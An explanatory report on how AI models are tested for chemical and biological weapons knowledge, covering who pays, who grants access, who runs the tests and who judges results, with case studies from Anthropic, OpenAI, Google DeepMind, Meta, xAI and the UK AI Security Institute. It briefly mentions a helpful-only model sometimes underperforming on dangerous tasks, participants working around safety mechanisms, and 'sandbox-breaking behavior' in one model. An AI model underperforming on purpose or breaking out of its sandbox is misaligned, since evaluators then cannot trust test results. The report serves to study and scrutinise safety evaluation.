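# Who pays for and carries out tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge in AI

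## What is tested, and who takes part in a test?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include a good deal of biology and chemistry. Since 2023, AI companies, governments and research groups have been testing whether these models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the models tested come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. A developer uses the results to decide which protections a model needs, and often publishes some of them in a system card, the report released with the model.

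A developer can do all of this alone or share the work with contractors, nonprofits, universities or government institutes. Any of them may pay for it. It matters who does each part because the results leave a lot of room for judgement, though how much depends on the kind of test.

### Five kinds of test

The knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers, is the cheapest kind of test to repeat. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the model reads about a laboratory experiment that needs troubleshooting and picks out the factors worth changing. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had matched the median virologist in their own narrow specialty, and that models had little room left to improve on many biology benchmarks.

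The expense of a benchmark comes at the start, when experts write the questions, agree on the answers and often sit the test themselves to provide a human score for comparison. After that, software can put the questions to every new model. Free-text answers cost more because somebody has to mark them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, described expert marking as often the most credible method for complicated tasks, but slow and expensive. Usually another model does the marking instead, but models tend to favour answers from their own family.

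An agentic evaluation gives the model software tools and a task with many steps. In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, the model writes scripts and protocols for biological tasks, and SecureBio has tried some of the protocols in a laboratory. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a nonprofit American think tank, found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that models could manage their first interactions with specialised biology software, which might lower the expertise needed to use it. These tests need programmers as well as biologists, and the score depends heavily on the set-up. For example, switching a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change the score, and evaluators do not always report the setting. That example comes from *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's plan for a group of evaluators from China,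 Europe and the United States that the nonprofit helps to convene.

In red teaming, experts probe a model by hand to see what harmful help they can get out of it. This mainly takes senior people's time. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic expected it to take 100 hours or more of joint work by subject specialists and people who know language models well. The results are largely expert opinion, and experts disagree. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* described experts' conclusions about a later model as mixed.

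An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. It comes closest to answering the question that worries people, whether AI would help someone cause harm, but it can take a great deal of time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either a model or the internet for five laboratory tasks. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory with moderate biological containment. That is 156 hours of bench time, not including ethics review, recruiting or supervision. Computer-based versions need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47 people had science backgrounds and some programming experience, and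 most of them completed a single coding or agentic task.

The last kind, the safeguard test, checks whether a model refuses or blocks dangerous requests. Testers need access to the product as the public would use it, including its filters, and time to try to get around them. A good result is evidence that those controls work in that configuration, but it does not show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, a distinction NTI insists on.

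The categories overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, lists one RAND study as both red teaming and a controlled study.

None of the five measures the probability of an attack. That probability depends on whether anyone wants to carry one out, can get the materials, has the hands-on skill and avoids detection, and a test of a model measures almost none of this. NTI explains that to estimate risk from a score, an analyst has to specify an attacker, a setting and a route to harm, then show that the model removes an obstacle on that route or makes the harm worse. If the main obstacle is laboratory skill, a higher score on a knowledge benchmark may mean very little added risk.

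There have also been far too few biological attacks to work out how many extra attacks a given rise in test scores would bring. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, counted 36 attacks with a biological weapon among the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering fifty years, or about 0.02 percent. The median death toll of those 36 attacks was zero.

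### Why testers ask for a model that does not refuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This makes it harder to test what a model knows, because a model that refuses to answer can score as low as one that doesn't know the answer. Testers therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals.

Two early studies show how refusals affect a test. Mouton and colleagues gave their teams two models that still refused some questions. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary web searches, and the other's guardrails slowed its teams down. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave biology experts a research-only GPT-4 it had built to answer directly. Students got the standard model and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to work around its safety mechanisms.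 By one count, about 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'.

Security is another reason to test a model without safeguards. Safeguards can fail, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a test without them approximates what an attacker would have after getting past them. They recommend testing both with and without safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many biological tests other than safeguard tests already take place before the developer adds its mitigations. However, McCaslin and colleagues note that the safeguarded version sometimes scores higher, which suggests that the extra training used to remove refusals and produce a helpful-only model can damage its abilities.

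Only the developer can supply such a version of a model whose inner workings are secret, so even a well-funded outside evaluator with excellent biologists may be unable to run the test if the developer refuses. Developers have reasons to be careful. OpenAI's experts worked at a secure site, under observation and without their phones, and lost access when the experiment ended.

### Who pays, who grants access, who runs the test and who judges

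Every test involves four jobs: paying for it, giving testers access to the model, running the test, and judging what the result means. Whoever grants access also decides which version of the model the testers see and for how long. Running the test includes writing the tasks, finding participants and marking the answers. Judging the result can mean, for instance, assessing whether the model needs stronger safeguards before release.

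In an invented example, a company called Northlake wants to know whether its new model helps beginners with difficult laboratory work. Eighty biology students plan and troubleshoot a harmless procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. Half of them can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Markers score the plans out of 10 without knowing which students had the model. The students with the model average 6.4 and the others average 5.5, a gap of 0.9.

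| Role | One company does everything | Four bodies share the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | Northlake, from its safety budget | A charitable foundation, through a grant |
| Grants access | Northlake's engineers hand over the helpful-only model the same day | Northlake, under a contract that fixes the dates, the security rules and the version |
| Runs the test | Northlake's staff recruit the students and mark the plans | A university team |
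| Judges | Northlake's risk committee, against a threshold that Northlake wrote | A government institute, against a threshold that it fixed before the test |

Both arrangements can produce the same 0.9. When Northlake does everything, its own employees decide that 0.9 is too small to matter, and the firm loses money if the release is delayed. They know the model better than anyone and may well be right, but outsiders have perhaps a paragraph in the system card by which to judge. When four bodies share the work, the institute has no product to launch, and the university can publish an unwelcome result if the contract allows it.

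The shared version is slower, and Northlake still has a lot of control over it. If Northlake supplied the ordinary, refusing model instead of the helpful-only one, the gap might fall to 0.3, and the model would look safer without having changed. The foundation may not be neutral either, since a funder that worries about AI may find a large gap more interesting than a small one. Involving more institutions also doesn't increase the number of students beyond eighty, and neither arrangement shows what a result of 0.9 on a harmless stand-in means for a real attack.

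In real tests, these roles usually overlap. The Frontier Model Forum and the funder Sentinel Bio were among the backers of the 2026 novice laboratory trial, and each had one representative on its advisory board. The board was consulted on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the funders had no authority over design or implementation, but they could give their views through their representatives on the board. RAND addresses the same problem by stating in its 2026 report on biological software that clients, donors and grantors have no influence over its findings.

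Judging the results is the hardest part of a test for outsiders to inspect. Developers usually compare results with capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these thresholds are difficult to set for biology. McCaslin and colleagues say that in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure. They want developers to report how much time there was to interpret the results before deployment, what evidence would have overturned the conclusion, and whether anyone notable disagreed.

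A reader who wants to judge the result independently then finds that some details are secret, in some cases with good reason. Test details can be an information hazard, which is true information that could cause harm if published. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* weighs this risk against two benefits of openness, public trust and the chance for other researchers to repeat the work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in its own report.

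### Why biology has had more attention than chemistry

Chemical weapons are tested for too, and STREAM covers both fields, but the large majority of early studies were about biology. This is probably because an infectious agent could harm more people in the worst case, since it can spread from one person to the next, while a chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches. In RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, researchers from RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security based their call for better testing on this potential for spread.

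Commercial interest probably plays a part, because developers want their models to be good at biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) opens with companies and researchers who use Claude for biological work, then turns to misuse of the same capabilities. Habit may also matter. Anthropic chose biology as the test project for its first red teaming of this kind, and a new study is easier to set up in a field where specialists have already written questions and worked out methods.

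### The first studies, 2023–2024

Anthropic published its account of that project in July 2023. Over six months, it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who used a private connection to the model without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. Anthropic concluded that models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. It thought the help they gave an attacker was probably small but growing fast, and that serious risks might arrive in two to three years. It withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive to publish.

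The post did not name the experts. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a US Senate forum that Anthropic had approached his firm to red-team its models. Gryphon, a biosecurity consultancy that Deloitte later bought, wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers can vary between attempts. The models got almost all of the questions right at least sometimes, and simulated earlier versions did significantly worse. Neither account gives the financial terms, though both are consistent with Anthropic having paid.

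This work had no comparison group, so it could not show whether a model was more useful than a search engine. In a RAND study of that question, Mouton and colleagues had 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, write attack plans for fictional groups in fifteen teams of three. Each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The main comparison involved twelve teams, eight with a model and four without. Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans on a 9-point scale. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). RAND funded the study from donations and its own operating income, and AI laboratories provided access to the models.

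One side had four teams, so the test could have detected only a very large effect, and the models' refusals made the result even harder to interpret. The researchers thought that a team's make-up mattered more than access to a model. An extra team with expertise in getting round safeguards produced the best plan, but it earned its biology score mainly by reading the academic literature carefully.

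In December 2023, a month before RAND's final report on the same exercise, Casagrande told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary. RAND's report led with the combined score, which showed no significant difference. Both organisations had taken part in the research, so their different accounts suggest that the judging can matter a lot.

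OpenAI's study, published on 31 January 2024, tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half used only the internet. Gryphon wrote the five tasks, trained the participants and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, which OpenAI called "at most a mild uplift". The two groups' gains are hard to compare because only the experts had the version that did not refuse. OpenAI does not say outright that it paid for the study, but its complaints about the cost of participants, software and security imply that it did. Casagrande co-wrote the paper.

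Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, a standard precaution against lucky results. According to a footnote, total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. OpenAI also argued that the usual statistics suit this subject badly because they guard mainly against false alarms, while a missed danger could do far more harm. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that policymakers should not treat either study as conclusive and should use both to design better ones.

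In 2023, Anthropic asked for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security tests. Britain and the United States each provided one by setting up an AI Safety Institute after the AI safety summit that Britain hosted that November. These are now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Frontier Model Forum's list of their early work includes benchmark results from the British institute in 2024 and a joint test of OpenAI's o1 before its release, which used both benchmarks and red teaming. Public money paid for the institutes' staff, but OpenAI still had to supply the model.

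## What do AI developers test themselves, and whom do they hire to help?

Developers run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September 2026, that its own staff ran most of the evaluations. Outside firms wrote some of the tests and marked some of the answers, and outside specialists took part in the red teaming. Anthropic's employees then combined the evidence and decided what it meant.

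### How Anthropic reaches a decision

A developer's testing starts with a policy it writes for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage and to use it. A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team that could get from design to deployment with the model's help instead of having to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

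Next, staff choose the tests, and they choose fewer for models they expect to be weaker. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model released in June, the company ran only automated tests. It skipped expert red teaming, an uplift study and dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons because the model did not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In a summary on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives the same reason for running only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October.

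This saves experts' time for the models that matter most, but the company has to decide how capable a model is before using its best methods to test it. The answer isn't always obvious. Haiku 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1, a much larger and more expensive model, on one part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic still judged Haiku 5.5 well below Mythos 5.1 overall, because it struggled to design new sequences and to complete longer, open-ended research tasks.

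The results then go to company leaders for a decision. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the biology team wrote up its findings and a separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised them. The company also consulted external experts on the final results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. By June, for Sonnet 5, Anthropic described a shorter process in which specialists document their findings, collect internal feedback and pass everything to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision.

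Anthropic says the external evaluators it works with contribute to its risk judgements and launch decisions, but nobody outside the company can make decisions at any stage or stop a launch.

### The CB-1 and CB-2 decisions

Anthropic no longer tries very hard to determine whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold. It says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it is difficult to be fully confident either way, so it assumes the model has crossed the threshold and applies the matching protections. These include classifiers (programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. With these protections, Anthropic considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

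As a result, another high score on a CB-1 test changes very little. The CB-2 decision matters more, and so far Anthropic has always judged that its models fell short of CB-2: Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November.

Anthropic described its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 as a much less clear judgement, and accepted that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

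The wording of the threshold also changed during 2026. CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers to develop new weapons, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, not a change of substance, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms and policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, puts the change under the heading "Updated threshold".

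The new wording is arguably clearer. "Significantly help" is vague, since a good search engine significantly helps a scientist, while the new text at least describes a situation that testers can try to imitate. But the new text is also harder to satisfy, and Anthropic adopted it around the time its models began to look as though they might satisfy the old one. An outsider can't tell which consideration mattered more.

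Anthropic put broader biology restrictions on the public version of Mythos 5.1 and on Opus 5.5, although it judged that neither had crossed the CB-2 threshold. These restrictions also limit legitimate research that could be used to cause harm. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower filters.

### Who helped to test Mythos 5.1

Anthropic bought or borrowed much of its automated test suite. It developed two long agentic virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, an American scientific consultancy. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied two tests of biological design based on unpublished data, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

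For each test, Anthropic sets a mark above which it considers the result notable.

| Automated test | Built with | Anthropic's mark | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | 0.221, the average expert score | 0.58 |
| DNA screening test | SecureBio | Meets every criterion for all 10 targets by at least one method | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 |
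| RNA prediction and design | Dyno Therapeutics | Above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, with a higher mark at the best participant | Passed the lower mark on both parts |
| Prediction of whether modified virus shells assemble | Dyno Therapeutics | Better than a standard protein model, using reasoning alone | Passed |

Mythos 5.1 passed every test except the one on DNA screening. Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a laboratory.

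The RNA test allows an unusually good comparison with humans, because Dyno has given it since 2018 to people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology and marked the models' answers with the same rubric. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts predicted the sequences' properties better than any of the 57 people had. Anthropic still calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient", because designing a sequence on a computer is one early stage of a long process. The models also worked under different conditions, with two hours of computing time and a powerful processor, while the people were asked to spend no more than two to three hours.

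For the rest of the evaluation, Anthropic assembled a panel of specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to work through attack scenarios with the model. They mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version. The experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. Anthropic does not give the panel's size, but details in the card imply that at least three chemists took part.

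Of the three chemists, two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4. With so few chemists, choosing one different person could have changed the overall result, and Anthropic does not explain why the third chemist's experience was so different.

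Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, ran a separate exercise on a harmless version of the problem. Five biologists with PhDs, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The exercise was meant to test whether a model could make up for missing expertise, which is close to what CB-2 covers.

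Teams of specialists using the model scored only slightly higher than teams of non-specialists using it. Independent graders could not reliably tell their plans apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were better at spotting technical details that the model missed, but five teams are too few to measure that advantage. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no group working without it to test that opinion.

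Anthropic also used its own STEM Fellows as red teamers for the first time. The fellows tried to develop plans for new weapons with the model, and reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found the model useful for sorting good ideas from bad, but they had to rely on their own knowledge to ask the right questions.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 because it had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. These findings come almost entirely from the work with people, as MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, also observes. The automated tests don't measure judgement, so they could not have shown that the model lacks it, though they could have raised more alarm.

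The experts used a helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspects that removing the safeguards made some of the model's weaknesses worse. It also saw this version occasionally refuse dangerous tasks or underperform on them. Anthropic doesn't believe this affected the conclusion. But if a decision depends on the model's weaknesses, any weaknesses added in preparing the test version would make the model look safer than it is.

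### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Three outside organisations tested the model before its November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026): the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR's part concerned AI research, not biology.

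The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the biological results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Two exercises had 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier.

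No plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, but objected that Anthropic had not explained what result would have led to the opposite one. This seems to be the main weakness of the process. Passing the numerical thresholds on the automated tests does not trigger CB-2, and Anthropic has published no threshold for the expert exercises, which matter most to the decision. If the graders had estimated 30 working days, or if one plan had scored 6 for feasibility, readers would not know whether Anthropic was obliged to act.

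Before testing a model, a company could write down a few combinations of results that would change its mind about whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. It could fairly object to a single cutoff score, because no one number captures that ability and a fixed cutoff would encourage false precision.

### The May 2025 acquisition trial

Anthropic's best-known controlled study came earlier and had a more conventional design. In May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company tested whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work.

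*Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises how the trials were run. Each group had 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Sepal AI and Mercor, two firms that find skilled contractors for AI companies, supplied the participants. Deloitte, which by then owned Gryphon, graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

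Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored on average about two and a half times as high as those written with the internet alone, a large difference compared with the studies of 2023 and 2024. Some of it may come from improvements in the model and some from the study's design, since Anthropic gave participants a version that did not refuse. But the groups were very small, so one unusually able or unmotivated contractor could have changed an average considerably. People who find work through a staffing platform may also differ from the people the threshold describes.

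According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its name at that time for its stricter set of safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help that called for them. The trial was one of about ten pieces of evidence, along with red teaming, knowledge questions and virology tasks.

This arrangement kept the roles of Deloitte and the participants reasonably separate from Anthropic. Deloitte had no model to sell, and the participants did not work for Anthropic. But Anthropic chose the task, supplied the model, contracted for the participants and decided what the scores meant. The published summary does not include Deloitte's fee or the participants' pay.

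### OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices (people with a basic technical background in a relevant field) create known biological or chemical threats. This threshold is very close to CB-1. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

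OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and use software for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies applied stronger safeguards because their tests could no longer show that the models were safe without them.

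SecureBio, an outside tester, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored above every human expert on SecureBio's fixed sets of questions. It also did well on the agentic tasks, but SecureBio considered those results less conclusive.

SecureBio published its own summary of this work, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's description of what it found. Eight days is enough time to run existing benchmarks, but not to recruit people for an uplift study. Turning off the filters around a model also does not remove refusals learned in training, so the model may still refuse requests that a helpful-only model would answer.

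### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", with early-warning marks below them meant to leave time to respond. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning mark for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models described testing by independent groups with expertise in areas including these weapons. The groups chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. Google DeepMind paid them for their time but did not name them or publish their reports.

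That is one of the few plain statements by a developer about who paid. The missing names are a bigger problem than the payment, because without them readers can't judge the testers' competence or ask them whether the company summarised their findings fairly.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta starts from particular catastrophes and assesses how much a model would contribute to them. It committed not to release a model that would significantly help cause one until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model that would uniquely make one possible. In Meta's main published experiment, for the 2024 Llama 3 paper, pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictional biological or chemical attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama 3 as well. Meta found no significant benefit from the model.

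xAI put its bar somewhere else. In the risk policy it published in August 2025, the criterion for release was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is a safeguard test and sets no limit on what a model knows. Grok 4 scored far above the human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test in the same month.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven developers listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. It listed "None" for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. OpenAI had already run a study of 100 people and Meta an experiment with Llama 3, so "None" probably means that a developer had not published a trial for its models of that time.

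The table below gives a well-documented example for each company. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from 2024 and 2025, and all three companies have since released newer models.

| Developer | Tests run in-house | Outside contributors named | Who paid | Outside report published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, 2026) | Most of them, including automated tests and red teaming | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science, Dyno Therapeutics, Frontier Design Group | Undisclosed | No, Anthropic summarised the contributors' results in its own card |
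| OpenAI (GPT-5.5, 2026) | OpenAI's own tests under the Preparedness Framework | SecureBio | Undisclosed | Yes, by SecureBio |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5, 2025) | Tests against its critical capability levels | None, although outside groups took part | Google DeepMind paid the outside groups | No |
| Meta (Llama 3, 2024) | Uplift experiment with two-person teams | None | Undisclosed | No |
| xAI (Grok 4, 2025) | Knowledge benchmarks and refusal tests | SecureBio, as an author of one benchmark | Undisclosed | No |

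A named contributor may have done very little. SecureBio appears in three rows. It tested an unreleased model for OpenAI, but for xAI it had only helped write a set of questions that anyone with permission could use. Developers rarely say in their cards whether a contributor designed a test, ran it, checked the marking or agreed with the conclusion.

### The case for testing in-house

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments treats them as a supplement to developers' own testing. Developers defend this arrangement mainly on grounds of access, speed, security and expertise.

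The most convincing reason for developers to test their own models is that they have more access than outsiders. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, with and without safeguards, and for Sonnet 5 it reported the highest score any version achieved on each test. An outside evaluator usually sees one or two versions for a short time. Employees can also investigate an odd result the same day, for instance by checking whether a model scored low because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer.

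The speed of a test matters because developers now release models often. Between the start of September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one with novices would have taken up most of that period, even with participants recruited in advance. But this argument is partly circular, because developers set the release dates that make slow tests impractical.

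The security argument is that each additional person with access to a helpful-only model, or to the detailed results, could leak them. This risk is real, but developers already accept it when they think the help is worth having. For example, Anthropic's panel and Frontier Design Group's participants used a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards.

The need for expertise is a reason both to test in-house and to bring in outsiders. Anthropic reports that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help from its models, so an outside biologist who is new to them may underestimate what they can do. But Anthropic went to SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Dyno for biological knowledge or data that it did not have. This suggests that a good test needs both people skilled at using the model and experts in biology, though it doesn't settle who should employ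 them.

The obvious objection is that the company then judges its own product. All four arguments are about running tests, and none explains why the same company should also write the threshold, reword it, choose which evidence counts and make the final decision. A developer could keep testing in-house for access and speed, and still let someone else decide whether the results cross a threshold fixed beforehand.

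Money is at stake in that decision because biology safeguards block some legitimate work, which customers dislike. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 40 percent fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that it presented this as an improvement while saying the safeguards were as robust as before. A finding that the model had crossed CB-2 would probably have made it harder to loosen any safeguards.

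None of this shows that Anthropic or anyone else has reached a wrong answer. Anthropic assumes, without proof, that its models have crossed CB-1, and it loses some business as a result. It has also restricted biology research on models it places below CB-2. It published the chemist's score of 0 next to the two high scores, and it published graders' estimates that make its newest model look more capable than the one before.

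## What does the UK AI Security Institute do, and who pays for it?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government, and British taxpayers pay for it. Unlike AI developers, it does not sell models. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created it, explained the need for independent testing in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

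The institute has no regulatory power, so companies decide whether to submit their models for testing. It also keeps much of its research private, particularly on biology, where it has published less about individual models than it has for hacking.

### From taskforce to institute

The New York Times traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that even they had been surprised by the pace of AI development. That year the government set up a £100 million taskforce led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would take over its work.

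By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to progress reports on its blog. By May 2026, it had roughly 100 employees in total, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Hogarth is now its chair.

The government gave the AI Security Institute its current name on 14 February 2025 and narrowed its focus to threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government, which also wants AI companies' business, announced an agreement with Anthropic that was partly about using AI in public services.

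UK AISI's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes it part of a ministry rather than an independent regulator. That department may have changed in 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) thank a "Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade" for funding the supercomputer they used. Several of them work at the institute and ought to know which department they belong to, so the website may be out of date.

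### How much money it has

The New York Times reported that £360 million of government money backs the institute, but did not say over what period. The sum is very unlikely to be one year's budget and more likely to be a total for several years. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, so even 100 people on that salary would cost £14.5 million a year. Computing, laboratory work and contractors probably don't cost another £345 million a year.

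The same article compares the £360 million (about $480 million) with the roughly $10 million that CAISI, the American equivalent, will receive this year. The British figure is 48 times larger, but the two may not cover the same length of time. If the £360 million covered five years, for example, the British institute would have about $96 million a year, still almost ten times as much as CAISI, which tests many of the same models.

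In the Budget of October 2026, the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, itemises the package but again does not specify how many years the money covers. techUK had asked for more funding for the institute in its submission to the Treasury, so at least part of the industry supports giving more money to the body that tests its models.

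None of these figures shows how much the institute spends on chemical and biological work. The institute also works on cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, the strength of safeguards and the effects of AI on people, and neither the £360 million nor the £120 million is broken down by area.

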